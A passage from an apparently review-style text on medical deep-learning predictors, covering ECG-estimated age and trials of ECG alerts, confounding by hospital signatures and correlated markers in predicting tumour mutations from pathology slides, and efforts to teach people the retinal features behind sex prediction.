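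Emilly Lima and colleagues reported in 2021 that people whose ECG age was more than eight years above their real age died at 1.79 times the rate of people whose two ages were within eight years of each other. People whose ECG age was more than eight years below their real age died at 0.78 times the rate of that same comparison group. *Artificial intelligence-estimated biological heart age using a 12-lead electrocardiogram predicts mortality* (2023) also links ECG age to deaths and heart disease. *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* (2025) found that the gap between ECG age and real age helped predict new cardiovascular disease in Tromsø, Norway. Daehoon Kim and colleagues, in an abstract in *Oral Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*, associate the gap with atrial fibrillation, and report the same association for people whose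 sex a network misidentifies.

The gap needs a correction before anyone can interpret it. When an electrocardiogram leaves a patient's age uncertain, an estimate closer to the average age reduces the network's average error. The network therefore tends to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Suppose the average patient is 60 and the network accounts for 70% of the variation in age, as Mayo's did. If it is well calibrated, its average estimate will be 46 for 40-year-olds and 74 for 80-year-olds. Without a correction, old people would look healthy for their age and young people would look ill.

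The Tromsø researchers removed this effect by fitting a straight line to the gaps:

estimated age − real age = β₀ + β₁ × real age

They then subtracted the line's value at each person's age from that person's estimate. The difference measures how old the ECG looks compared with those of other people of the same age.

*Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* lists "heart age", "cardiac age" and "vascular age" among the terms researchers use for ECG age. The calculation doesn't measure the heart's tissue or the blood vessels, although the terms sound like discoveries about the body. ECG age is the output of a network, like "retinal maleness", but there is more reason to consider it useful because it predicts things the network was not trained to predict. Even so, a doctor who learns that a patient's ECG looks 12 years too old still doesn't know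 what is wrong or what to treat.

### Compressing the tracing into a few dozen numbers

An autoencoder offers a partial explanation of what such networks use. It consists of two networks trained together. One compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called factors, and the other redraws the heartbeat from the list. In the version that ECG researchers use, training minimises

reconstruction error + β × *D*

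where *D* grows as the factors depart from independent bell curves, and β sets how much this matters. The penalty encourages each factor to describe a different aspect of the heartbeat. Researchers can then change one factor, redraw the heartbeat and look at the difference.

In *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025) took an autoencoder trained on 1,144,331 ECGs and adapted it to volunteers from UK Biobank. Heartbeats redrawn from its 32 factors had a correlation of 0.963 with the originals. Several factors overlapped with standard measurements. One had a correlation of 0.76 with the PR interval, another 0.71 with heart rate, and another −0.70 with the QT interval. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so the PR interval accounts for only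 about 58% of the variation in the factor closest to it.

The factors also contained information that the standard ECG measurements lack. Together with age and sex, they explained 49% of the variation in the mass of the left lower chamber and 14% of the variation in ejection fraction, both measured by MRI. The factors did better than the standard ECG measurements for every MRI measurement of the heart that the team examined.

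Eleven of the factors described only subtle variations in shape, but they accounted for 73 of the 164 places in the genome where the team found a link between a genetic variant and a factor. This is good evidence that the variations are not purely noise or artefact, because a person's genes do not depend on which ECG machine a clinic uses. Some of the subtle variation may still come from outside the heart, since 34 of the places are also linked to height, and a person's build affects how the heart's signals reach the skin.

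In 2022, Rutger van de Leur and colleagues tested how much accuracy the factors keep by comparing a model that used only 21 factors with an ordinary network. The factor model detected a reduced ejection fraction with an AUC of 0.90, against 0.91 for the ordinary network. For death within a year the figures were 0.76 and 0.75, and for standard ECG diagnoses 0.94 and 0.96.

This is consistent with the 14% for ejection fraction in UK Biobank. Most of those volunteers had healthy hearts, and it is easier to pick out a badly weakened heart than to rank healthy ones.

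Van de Leur's result supports Rudin, since the simpler model performed almost as well as the more complex one. It is also evidence against the idea that the signal for weak pumping is spread over hundreds of cues. But the 21 factors cannot be named until someone describes what each one does to the heartbeat.

### What happened when doctors used the predictions

The testing view depends on trials with patients. The largest early one was EAGLE, which tested Mayo's network for detecting weak pumping of the heart in ordinary primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 120 teams of clinicians to receive the network's results or to carry on as usual. In 2021, Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues reported the outcome for 22,641 patients.

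| | With the network's results | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| The same, among patients the network flagged | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Echocardiogram, among patients the network flagged | 49.6% | 38.1% |

Giving clinicians the network's results led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients, with little increase in scanning overall. Doctors can treat a weak heart, so an earlier diagnosis should help, but the trial did not measure whether these patients lived longer. About half of the flagged patients did not get a scan even when their clinicians had the result, so the trial's outcome depended on the clinicians' decisions as well as the network's accuracy.

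In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported a trial in Taiwan that did measure deaths. It included 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. In one group, physicians received an alert when a network classified a patient's ECG as showing a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 0.83, with a margin of error from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small.

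Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care when their physicians got alerts. In that group, 0.2% died of heart problems with the alerts and 2.4% without them. A reduction of more than 90% is suspiciously large, and it is based on few deaths. The researchers do not know exactly how the alerts saved lives.

This is what the testing view predicts, since patients benefited although nobody could name the features behind the alerts. But the trial compared the network's alerts only with having no alerts, and an alert based on age, heart rate and a few blood tests might have drawn physicians' attention to many of the same patients. To show that the unnamed features themselves save lives, researchers would have to compare the network's alerts with alerts from a good score based on named features.

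Newer networks look for several kinds of structural heart disease at once, including faulty valves and thickened muscle. Timothy Poterucha and colleagues trained one of them, EchoNext, on more than a million ECGs paired with heart scans, and described it in *Nature* in 2025. On the same set of ECGs, EchoNext was right 77% of the time and 13 cardiologists were right 64% of the time. The team also used a network to choose patients for scans in a small clinical trial, and found disease that nobody had diagnosed. This does not show that patients live longer because their disease was found.

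The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Mayo's weak-pumping network for emergency use in COVID-19 patients in 2020. In 2023 it cleared a version for general sale by Anumana, a company that Mayo helped to found. Clearance requires less evidence than the testing view does. As Oakden-Rayner explains, the agency lets companies sell low- and medium-risk AI systems without a randomised trial, provided they monitor the systems afterwards. American clinics adopted an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms in the 1990s and 2000s because laboratory results were promising, but it brought no clear benefit to patients and may have harmed some.

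### When the patients or the machines change

The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a predictor's input depends on the local machines, the filters that clean up the signal, and which patients get an ECG. A trial shows that a predictor worked with one combination of these. Without knowing which features it uses, scientists can't tell in advance which changes will affect its accuracy.

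This problem has already occurred with Mayo's weak-pumping network. Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, tested it on 4,277 people from the general population of two Russian cities. The AUC fell from 0.93 in the original study to 0.82, and the share of people with weak pumping whom the network flagged at its original cutoff fell from 86.3% to 26.9%. The 26.9% figure is imprecise because very few of the Russian participants had the condition. The network still ranked people fairly well, and a lower cutoff would have caught more cases, but a clinic that kept the original cutoff could have missed most of them.

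A fall in performance can also be misleading. Daehoon Kim and colleagues found that one network's age estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with real age in a large Brazilian collection but only 0.53 in UK Biobank. The network could be working about equally well in both, because UK Biobank has no young adults and correlations shrink when everyone is of a similar age. If the network's estimates scattered around the true age with a standard deviation of ten years, the correlation would be about 0.86 in a population whose ages have a standard deviation of 17 years, and about 0.61 where it is 7.7 years, as it was among the volunteers in Yeung and colleagues' study.

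In a third collection, of patients with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, the correlation was 0.60. When the network predicted the wrong age for one of these patients, it might have failed, or it might have correctly responded to a damaged heart. Researchers cannot tell which from the correlation alone.

### Whether monitoring can replace understanding

Defenders of the testing view would answer that hospitals should keep checking a predictor after they install it. This works best when every patient's true result is known soon after the prediction. A network that estimates potassium from an ECG is easy to check, because a blood test can measure potassium within hours.

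Predictions of weak pumping are harder to check, because patients whom the network clears seldom have a scan. The network flagged about 6% of patients, and the EAGLE figures imply that only about 17% of the unflagged patients in the intervention group had an echocardiogram. A hospital that relied on routine scans would learn about many of the false alarms but few of the missed cases. It could learn about the missed cases by scanning a random sample of the patients the network had cleared, which costs money but doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

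A network that predicts deaths can look less accurate when doctors act on its warnings. If it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would die without extra care, and doctors save ten of them, the hospital's records will show 20 deaths and the network will seem to have overestimated the risk. To measure its accuracy properly, the hospital would have to withhold some of the warnings, which is hard to justify once a trial has shown that they save lives.

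Siontis and colleagues recommend that experts regularly read a sample of ECGs without seeing the network's output, so that the hospital can compare the two. This is a sensible check on software that does a cardiologist's ordinary job, but it cannot check software that uses a normal-looking ECG to predict hidden atrial fibrillation or death, because the experts have no prediction of their own to compare.

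Naming the feature would help most just before a change in equipment, drugs or patients. If engineers knew that a network relied on the PR interval, they could check whether a new machine measured it the same way before connecting any patients. If the feature has no name, they can still record the same people on both machines and compare the scores, which would catch many equipment problems. They cannot do the same for a new drug that alters the ECG, or for a group of patients the hospital has not treated before.

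How much this matters depends on what doctors do with the prediction. Blood thinners help patients with confirmed atrial fibrillation, but for stroke patients without it they increase the risk of bleeding and bring no benefit. A careful doctor uses the network's score to decide who should wear a heart monitor, and prescribes blood thinners only if the monitor detects atrial fibrillation. If the network's features stop working, some patients will wear a monitor unnecessarily and others who need one won't get it, but nobody will take a dangerous drug because of the score alone. No test can confirm that a patient will die within a year, so a doctor who acts on that prediction has to trust the network.

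## Tumour biology or confounding: predicting gene mutations from microscope slides

If a network predicts that a tumour carries a particular gene mutation, a laboratory can check by sequencing the tumour's DNA. This makes cancer slides useful for testing whether a predictor relies on information about the patient or on how the data were collected. Researchers have slides and sequencing results for thousands of tumours from many hospitals. They can restrict the comparison to tumours that come from the same hospital or share some other property, and see how much of the accuracy remains.

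### From a tumour to a score

After a biopsy or an operation, a laboratory usually soaks the tissue in formalin, sets it in wax and cuts it into very thin slices. A technician then stains the slices with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The result is called an H&E slide. Pathologists use these slides to diagnose nearly every cancer. They also use them to judge the tumour's grade, which is how abnormal its cells and their arrangement look.

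A mutation's effects may be visible on a slide even though the DNA sequence is not, and *Mapping Driver Mutations to Histopathological Subtypes in Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* suggests how. A driver mutation, one that helps cause the cancer, changes the signals inside a cell, and those signals affect which genes the cell uses and how the tissue grows. The paper's network classified thyroid tumours by whether they had a mutation in the BRAF gene or in the RAS genes, with an AUC of 0.951 in the final test. Its scores also tracked the pattern of gene activity that goes with each mutation.

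A scanned slide contains around ten billion pixels, according to *Joint analysis of histopathology image features and gene expression in breast cancer*. That is too many for a network to process at once, so a program cuts the slide into small squares called tiles. Ten billion pixels would make about 200,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, though many are blank and the program discards them. Sequencing provides only one label for the whole slide, and nobody knows which tiles, if any, show the effect of the mutation.

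The early studies gave every tile its slide's label, trained a network on the tiles, and averaged the network's scores across each slide. Averaging can hide a sign that appears in only a small part of the slide. If only 10 of 10,000 tiles show it, they have a thousandth of the weight in the average.

Newer systems learn how much weight to give each tile. A foundation model, already trained on a huge number of unlabelled tiles, turns tile *i* into a list of numbers, *h*ᵢ. A small network gives the tile a relevance score, *s*ᵢ, and the program combines the tiles:

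*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

*z* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

The weights *a*ᵢ add up to one, so *z* is a weighted average of all the tiles. A final layer turns *z* into the slide's score. Training on the slide's single label adjusts both the final layer and the small network that sets the weights, so nobody has to mark the important tiles.

### The first results

Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues (2018), in *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images*, trained a network to predict mutations in six genes from lung tumour slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the main public collection of tumour slides and sequencing data. The review *Decoding pathology* reports AUCs above 0.733 for all six genes, with the highest, 0.85, for STK11. However, the test set was small. For EGFR, a gene that matters for treatment, the AUC was 0.826 with a margin of error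 from 0.628 to 0.979, so the true figure could have been anywhere from poor to nearly perfect.

A year later, *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer* (Kather, Pearson and colleagues, 2019) reported a model that predicted a defect in DNA repair. Its AUC was 0.84 on colorectal tumours from a German study that had supplied no training data, but only 0.69 on stomach tumours from Japan.

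In 2020, two studies in *Nature Cancer* extended the method to many cancers. Jakob Kather and colleagues predicted mutations, molecular subtypes and immune-related gene activity in more than 5,000 patients. Yu Fu and colleagues used 17,355 slides from 28 types of cancer and found visible patterns associated with mutations, duplication of the whole genome, and gene expression (how much RNA cells make from each gene). But up to 32% of the genetic changes that Fu's team could predict in TCGA's breast tumours could not be detected in outside data.

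Predictions of gene expression can be less surprising than they sound, because laboratories usually measure expression in tissue that mixes cancer cells with immune cells, fat and blood vessels. A network that recognises immune cells can predict that immune genes will be active without detecting anything new about the cancer. The same is true of predicting molecular subtypes, which group tumours by their patterns of expression. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* examined a related task, predicting three proteins that guide breast cancer treatment, and concluded that its models had mostly learned associations pathologists already knew.

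Spatial transcriptomics, a newer technique, measures gene expression at many points on a tissue slice. *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model* (2026) used such measurements to train a foundation model to match each small area's appearance with its gene expression. The training also improved the model's predictions of mutations.

### Targets with and without a known sign

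Kather set out to predict microsatellite instability (MSI), a favourable case because pathologists already knew some of its signs. Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. Cells often miscopy them, and if the system that repairs the errors is broken, the stretches change length. Mutations build up elsewhere too, and the resulting abnormal proteins attract immune cells. Tumours with MSI often contain many immune cells and a lot of mucus, and look less like the tissue they grew from. Doctors want to know whether a tumour has MSI because these tumours often respond to drugs that help the immune system attack cancer.

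*Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compared MSI with four mutated genes in the same group of colorectal cancer patients.

| Target | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| MSI | 0.94 ± 0.02 |
| BRAF | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| KRAS | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| PIK3CA | 0.57 ± 0.07 |
| NRAS | 0.52 ± 0.12 |

Pathologists have no reliable visual sign for the last three, and the network did not find much of one either. Larger models have not solved this problem. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, still rates predictions of KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA as too weak for clinical use. For MSI, it cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies in which networks flagged 90% of tumours with MSI and correctly ruled it out in 86% of the others. If 150 of every 1,000 colorectal tumours had MSI, such a network would flag 135 of them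 and 119 of the rest, so a laboratory would still need to test the flagged tumours.

The spatial transcriptomics study found the same pattern across five mutations in four cancers. Predictions were most accurate and generalised best to outside data for mutations with strong visible signs that pathologists already knew. This is some evidence against the idea that slides contain many strong signals nobody has noticed. It doesn't show that the networks use only the known signs, since a mutation with a large effect on tissue would be easier for both pathologists and networks to detect.

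STK11 is a more promising candidate for a gene whose mutations are predicted from an unnamed feature. Pathologists do not diagnose STK11 mutations by eye, yet Coudray's network predicted them better than mutations in the other five genes. Tumours with STK11 mutations tend to contain few immune cells, and the network might partly rely on this.

### Predicting EGFR mutations in a working hospital

The best evaluation so far under clinical conditions involves the gene EGFR. Some lung cancers depend on mutations in this gene, and doctors treat them with drugs that block its protein. Full sequencing takes two to three weeks, so many hospitals run a rapid test first. The rapid test uses tissue from a tiny biopsy and sometimes leaves too little to sequence.

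Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, fine-tuned an existing foundation model on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The AUC was 0.847 on other slides from the centre and 0.870 on outside collections. The AUC was about 0.90 for tumours that had started in the lung and 0.75 for those that had spread elsewhere, so the team focused on the first group.

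From May to August 2024, the team ran the model on new patients' slides as they arrived, without using the results in anyone's care. On 197 samples, the AUC was 0.890. The team also simulated a workflow in which patients needed the rapid test only when the model's score was neither very high nor very low. Depending on the cutoffs, this would have avoided 18% to 43% of rapid tests. Of the patients the workflow classified as having no EGFR mutation, 96% to 97% were classified correctly, compared with about 95% for the rapid test alone in earlier records. The model's results took a median of 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

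Confounding by differences in staining between hospitals is unlikely to explain the silent trial's AUC, because the trial took place at one cancer centre. The same reasoning applies to each outside hospital taken separately. The AUC was 0.870 to 0.884 at Mount Sinai in New York, depending on the scanner, 0.808 in Munich and 0.772 at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden. The model ranked patients well above chance at all three, though the Munich and Sahlgrenska groups were small.

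Campanella and colleagues plan to use the trial's data to seek regulatory approval. They do not propose replacing sequencing, because the model cannot tell apart EGFR mutations that need different drugs. The French company Owkin already has a European CE mark, obtained in 2022, for MSIntuit CRC, which screens colorectal tumours for MSI. In a validation study of 600 patients, the software flagged 96% to 98% of tumours with MSI and ruled out MSI in nearly half of the others, which would spare those patients a laboratory test.

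### Hospital signatures in the main public collection

Most of the early studies trained and tested their networks on TCGA. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that this is risky because the hospitals that contributed to TCGA differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue. Their patients also differ in how advanced their cancers are and which mutations those cancers carry. A network can therefore identify the hospital from the look of a slide and use that to predict the mutation.

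In six types of cancer, a network identified the hospital a slide came from with average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998. A second network, given the patients' clinical characteristics but no images, averaged only 0.623, so the slides must contain much more than differences in patients. Standardising the colours made the hospital slightly harder to identify, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method.

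To see whether staining could produce figures like these, the team altered the colour of a randomly chosen set of breast cancer slides from a single hospital. A network picked out the altered slides perfectly. After the team converted the images to a standardised greyscale, the AUC was still 0.934.

The main experiment compared two ways of testing a predictor. Both divided the patients into three groups, trained a network on two groups, tested it on the third, and rotated the groups. In the usual version, patients from one hospital could be in all three groups. In the stricter version, all of a hospital's patients were in the same group, so the network was always tested on patients from hospitals that were not in its training data. An optimisation program chose which hospitals to put together so that each group had a similar share of patients with the feature being predicted.

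The team did this for 58 facts about patients and tumours. On average, the AUC was 0.069 lower when the hospitals were kept apart. Of the 56 facts that networks could predict in the usual test, 20 were no longer detectable. The table lists some of the significant declines.

| Predicted fact | AUC with hospitals mixed | AUC with hospitals kept apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
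| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucus-rich tumour, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |

Some of the networks that predicted ancestry seem to have learned to associate the University of Chicago's staining with African ancestry. The university was the only contributor of breast tumours whose patients mostly had African ancestry. Networks that had trained on some of its slides were more likely to misclassify its patients of European ancestry as African.

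Predictions held up for most of the mutations that Howard's team tested, including TP53 in three cancers, BRAF in colorectal cancer and STK11 in lung cancer. They also held up for MSI, though one hospital had supplied most of the patients with a known MSI status, so that test was uneven. But predictions of immune subtypes, which are based on gene expression, depended on the hospital in half of the cancers.

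A prediction can fail this test without being an artefact. Some of the mutations are rare, so part of the decline could be due to chance. AUCs well below 0.5 also suggest that the estimates are noisy. A real sign of a mutation may be harder to recognise in slides with unfamiliar staining. Howard and colleagues add that a biological link present at only one hospital would also fail the test.

### Foundation models still encode the hospital

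Developers train foundation models on slides from far more patients than the 2018 networks had, which could help the models learn to ignore staining, but a model's output can still reveal where the tissue came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancers and five sources of tissue. A simple classifier using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the source 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83% of the time.

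They also measured which tiles each model treats as similar. For every tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar lists of numbers and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same source

adding up the counts over all tiles. An index above one means that tiles are grouped more by cancer than by source. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded it, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older Phikon.

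The source also affected mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by the labels of its nearest neighbours. When the nearest neighbours Phikon-v2 found led to a wrong answer, more than 95% of them came from the same source as the tile, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This method probably exaggerates the danger, because similarity depends on every number in the list, whereas a trained last layer can give little weight to the numbers that mainly reflect staining, as Glocker and colleagues' work on X-rays implies.

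*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), none was fully robust, and models trained on more data tended to do better. Standardising the stain and correcting the models' output, even together, did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

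Any predictor built on a foundation model can therefore still use hospital signatures, which help it most when nearly all the positive cases in its training data come from one hospital.

### Predicting one marker through another

A predictor can also pass every test for hospital effects and still not detect its target mutation. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues studied this problem in more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer in a 2026 *Nature Biomedical Engineering* paper. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with MSI, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. A network that learns to recognise MSI can therefore seem to recognise BRAF mutations.

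Suppose, for illustration, that half of colorectal tumours with a BRAF mutation have MSI, and a tenth of those without the mutation do. A perfect MSI detector would then predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.70, by the earlier formula for a mark that appears on only some images. That is 0.20 above chance, which would be over 60% of the 0.32 above chance for BRAF in the colorectal comparison, where the AUC was 0.82.

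A stratified test compares only tumours with the same MSI status. Researchers calculate the AUC separately for tumours with and without MSI. Within each group, MSI status does not help predict the mutation, so the AUC of a network that detects only MSI falls to 0.5. Researchers can do the same with grade, comparing high-grade tumours only with other high-grade tumours.

When the Warwick team ran such tests, accuracy fell substantially. They also checked how well a pathologist's grade alone predicted the same markers. On some tasks, grade scored about 75%, compared with just over 80% for the networks. If these scores are AUCs, for which chance is 50%, grade alone achieved about five sixths of the networks' improvement over chance.

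Tumour grade could also explain a description that appears to capture a mutation. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) generated descriptions of what its predictors responded to. Its predictor for TP53 mutations in lung cancer had an AUC of 0.811, and the description mentions large, irregular cells, prominent structures inside the nuclei, and dead tissue. A pathologist could find all of these features, but they are common in aggressive tumours, so the description may be of high-grade cancer rather than anything specific to TP53.

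When a study combines many types of cancer, a model can also predict a mutation by recognising the cancer type. *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026) handles this well by comparing its model with guesses based on cancer type alone. Mutational signatures are patterns of DNA damage that point to causes such as ageing or tobacco smoke. The model, trained on 7,063 tumours, identified the main signatures better than those guesses in 19 of 29 cancer types. In two kinds of lung cancer and one kind of kidney cancer, the guesses did as well or slightly better, including in outside data, so the slides added nothing to what the diagnosis already implied.

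The EGFR model needs a similar check for smoking. EGFR mutations are much more common in lung cancer patients who have never smoked, and smoking leaves pigment and damage in lung tissue. A network could therefore get part of its accuracy at any hospital by recognising a smoker's lungs. Testing it only on patients who have never smoked would show how much of its accuracy depends on this.

The model's mistakes suggest that smoking is not the whole explanation. Campanella and colleagues found that the tumours it confidently but wrongly labelled as having an EGFR mutation had mutations in related genes, such as ERBB2, or other changes that switch on similar growth signals. This fits the idea that several genes can disturb the same signal and that a slide shows the effect of that disturbance.

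### Biology that is not specific to the gene

MSI and high grade are properties of the tumour, and a hospital cannot introduce them by changing its stain, although the Warwick result is sometimes described as evidence of shortcuts. The artefact view therefore applies to predictors that recognise the hospital, but not to one that recognises MSI. The error in that case is treating MSI as a sign of BRAF mutation.

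A network that relies on MSI to predict BRAF mutations will tend to miss them in tumours without MSI, and those patients may get the wrong treatment. Testing the network separately on tumours with and without MSI reveals this weakness. Comparing it with tumour grade alone shows whether it adds anything to what the pathologist has already recorded.

Stratified tests are less good at showing whether a mutation changes how tissue looks. Suppose that losing TP53 makes a tumour's nuclei irregular, and the pathologist gives it a high grade for that reason. The grade then reflects the mutation's visible effect, and comparing only high-grade tumours would remove most of that effect. A low score within a grade could therefore mean either that the network relied on a confounder or that it detected a consequence of the mutation that the grade also captures. Stratifying also quickly makes the groups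 small, so the estimates are less certain.

### How much accuracy survives, and how to explain the rest

No single percentage applies to all these targets. When Howard's team used separate hospitals for training and testing, 36 of the 56 predictable facts (64%) could still be predicted. The average fall in AUC of 0.069 would remove about a third of the signal from a predictor with an AUC of 0.70, but only about a sixth from one with an AUC of 0.90. Predictions of MSI hold up well, and predictions of EGFR mutations work within individual hospitals. For markers that follow grade closely, perhaps a sixth of the signal remains after accounting for grade. Nobody has tested a large set of mutations while holding hospital, grade, cancer type and other mutations fixed at the same time.

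That would take many tumours, but the data are becoming available. *Multimodal Modeling of Detailed Cancer Subtypes and Molecular Features* (2026) pairs slides with sequencing from more than 60,000 patients. Even so, a larger comparison could not establish whether grade is a confounder or a consequence of the mutation.

Some tumours allow a better comparison because they acquire a mutation after they start growing, so only part of the tumour carries it. Researchers could sequence many small areas of one slice and see whether the predictor gives higher scores to the areas with the mutation. Both kinds of area would share the same patient, hospital, stain and scanner. This would rule out nearly every explanation proposed under the artefact view, though other mutations might have arisen in the same part of the tumour.

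Researchers would have to change a gene themselves to isolate its effect. They could grow miniature tumours from a single patient's cells, edit the gene in half of them, and preserve, stain and scan them all together. If the edited tumours got higher scores, the mutation must have caused a visible change that the predictor detects, even if only by raising the grade. Miniature tumours usually lack immune cells, so the experiment could miss signs that depend on those cells, such as the one that indicates MSI. Repeating the experiment in mice with working immune systems would cover that case.

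## Whether people can learn to see what the model sees

To explain how networks predict sex from retinal photographs, researchers have looked for differences between men's and women's eyes, measured them, and tried to teach people to see them. They cannot change a volunteer's sex and photograph the retina again, the way a laboratory can edit a gene in half of a batch of miniature tumours.

Korot and colleagues, whose network did worse on eyes with a diseased fovea, suggested that experts may never learn which features it uses, because people cannot combine tiny variations across billions of pixels.

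### Measurements that people can make

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, started from measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make. They photographed 112 healthy volunteers in Japan, whose average age was 26. They recorded the angles of the main arteries and veins around the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue in eight small circles around it. A statistical model that combined seven of these measurements reached an AUC of 0.779. (The paper calls this an accuracy of 77.9%, and later papers repeat the slip.)

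Men's retinas were redder than women's, which were greener and bluer. Yamashita's team thinks the red comes from the choroid, which is thinner in men and so lets its large vessels show through. This agrees with StylEx's candidate feature, more visible choroidal vessels in men. In women, the upper artery on the temple side also ran closer to the macula. But the study was small, and Delavari and colleagues point out that it tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

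Dieck and colleagues replied in a letter with the same title. They had started with a network, covering parts of photographs to see what it relied on, and had also arrived at the angles between blood vessels. The size and position of the disc and the fovea, which they marked by hand in 15,000 photographs, barely separated the sexes.

The researchers also tested a genetic explanation. Each of a woman's cells switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which could leave a patchwork in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female, so it must be relying on something else.

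A third group used a BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores. According to Delavari and colleagues, patches at the optic disc gave the most evidence for male and patches at the macula the most for female, but the group could not say what differed within them. If the network's results were near-perfect, as Delavari and colleagues also report, much of the signal must be in local detail, because a network that scores patches separately cannot measure the distance from the disc to the fovea or the angle between vessels in different patches.

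### Fourteen guesses and five survivors

Delavari and colleagues made the most systematic attempt. They used visualizations of the network's workings only to generate ideas, then tested those ideas on photographs not used in training.

The team trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes, taken from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. With only 3,306 training photographs, it reached AUCs of 0.658 on the public collection and 0.728 on the hospital's photographs. The team made heat maps and had a program alter photographs until the network scored them as more strongly male or female. The male versions gained a sharper optic disc and thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels. The team derived 14 specific predictions from these pictures.

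The team measured 100 new photographs and reported that nine predictions held up. When it retested those nine on 400 more photographs, five held up again. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Predicted difference in men | First test | Second test | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| More nodes, where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
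| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| More vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| More vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | no |
| More vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | no |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |

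Every difference shrank in the second test. That test is the better guide, because when researchers test many ideas on few photographs, the ones that pass tend to be those that chance has exaggerated.

By the paper's own figures, a tenth prediction, that men would have more vessel coverage at the macula, also passed the first test. The second test unfortunately does not include it, even though both the BagNet study and Korot's results point to that region.

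The five verified differences are small. The largest would give an AUC of only 0.58 on its own. All five together would give about 0.65 if they were independent, but branches, nodes and length all describe the same vessels. Counting those three as one lowers the figure to about 0.62. The darker area around the disc has the best outside support, since Yamashita's team, working in another country and with another method, found more green and blue there in women.

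Delavari and colleagues compared these features with the patients' sex but not with the network's scores. The search that the network prompted found what seem to be real differences between the sexes, but the network may rely on different ones.

### Fifteen minutes of training

The team then tried to teach people the differences. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs each looked at 100 pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked the man's. They then watched a presentation that described and illustrated the differences, and practised on 50 pairs with feedback after each choice. The training took about 15 minutes. Afterwards, they repeated the 100-pair test without feedback.

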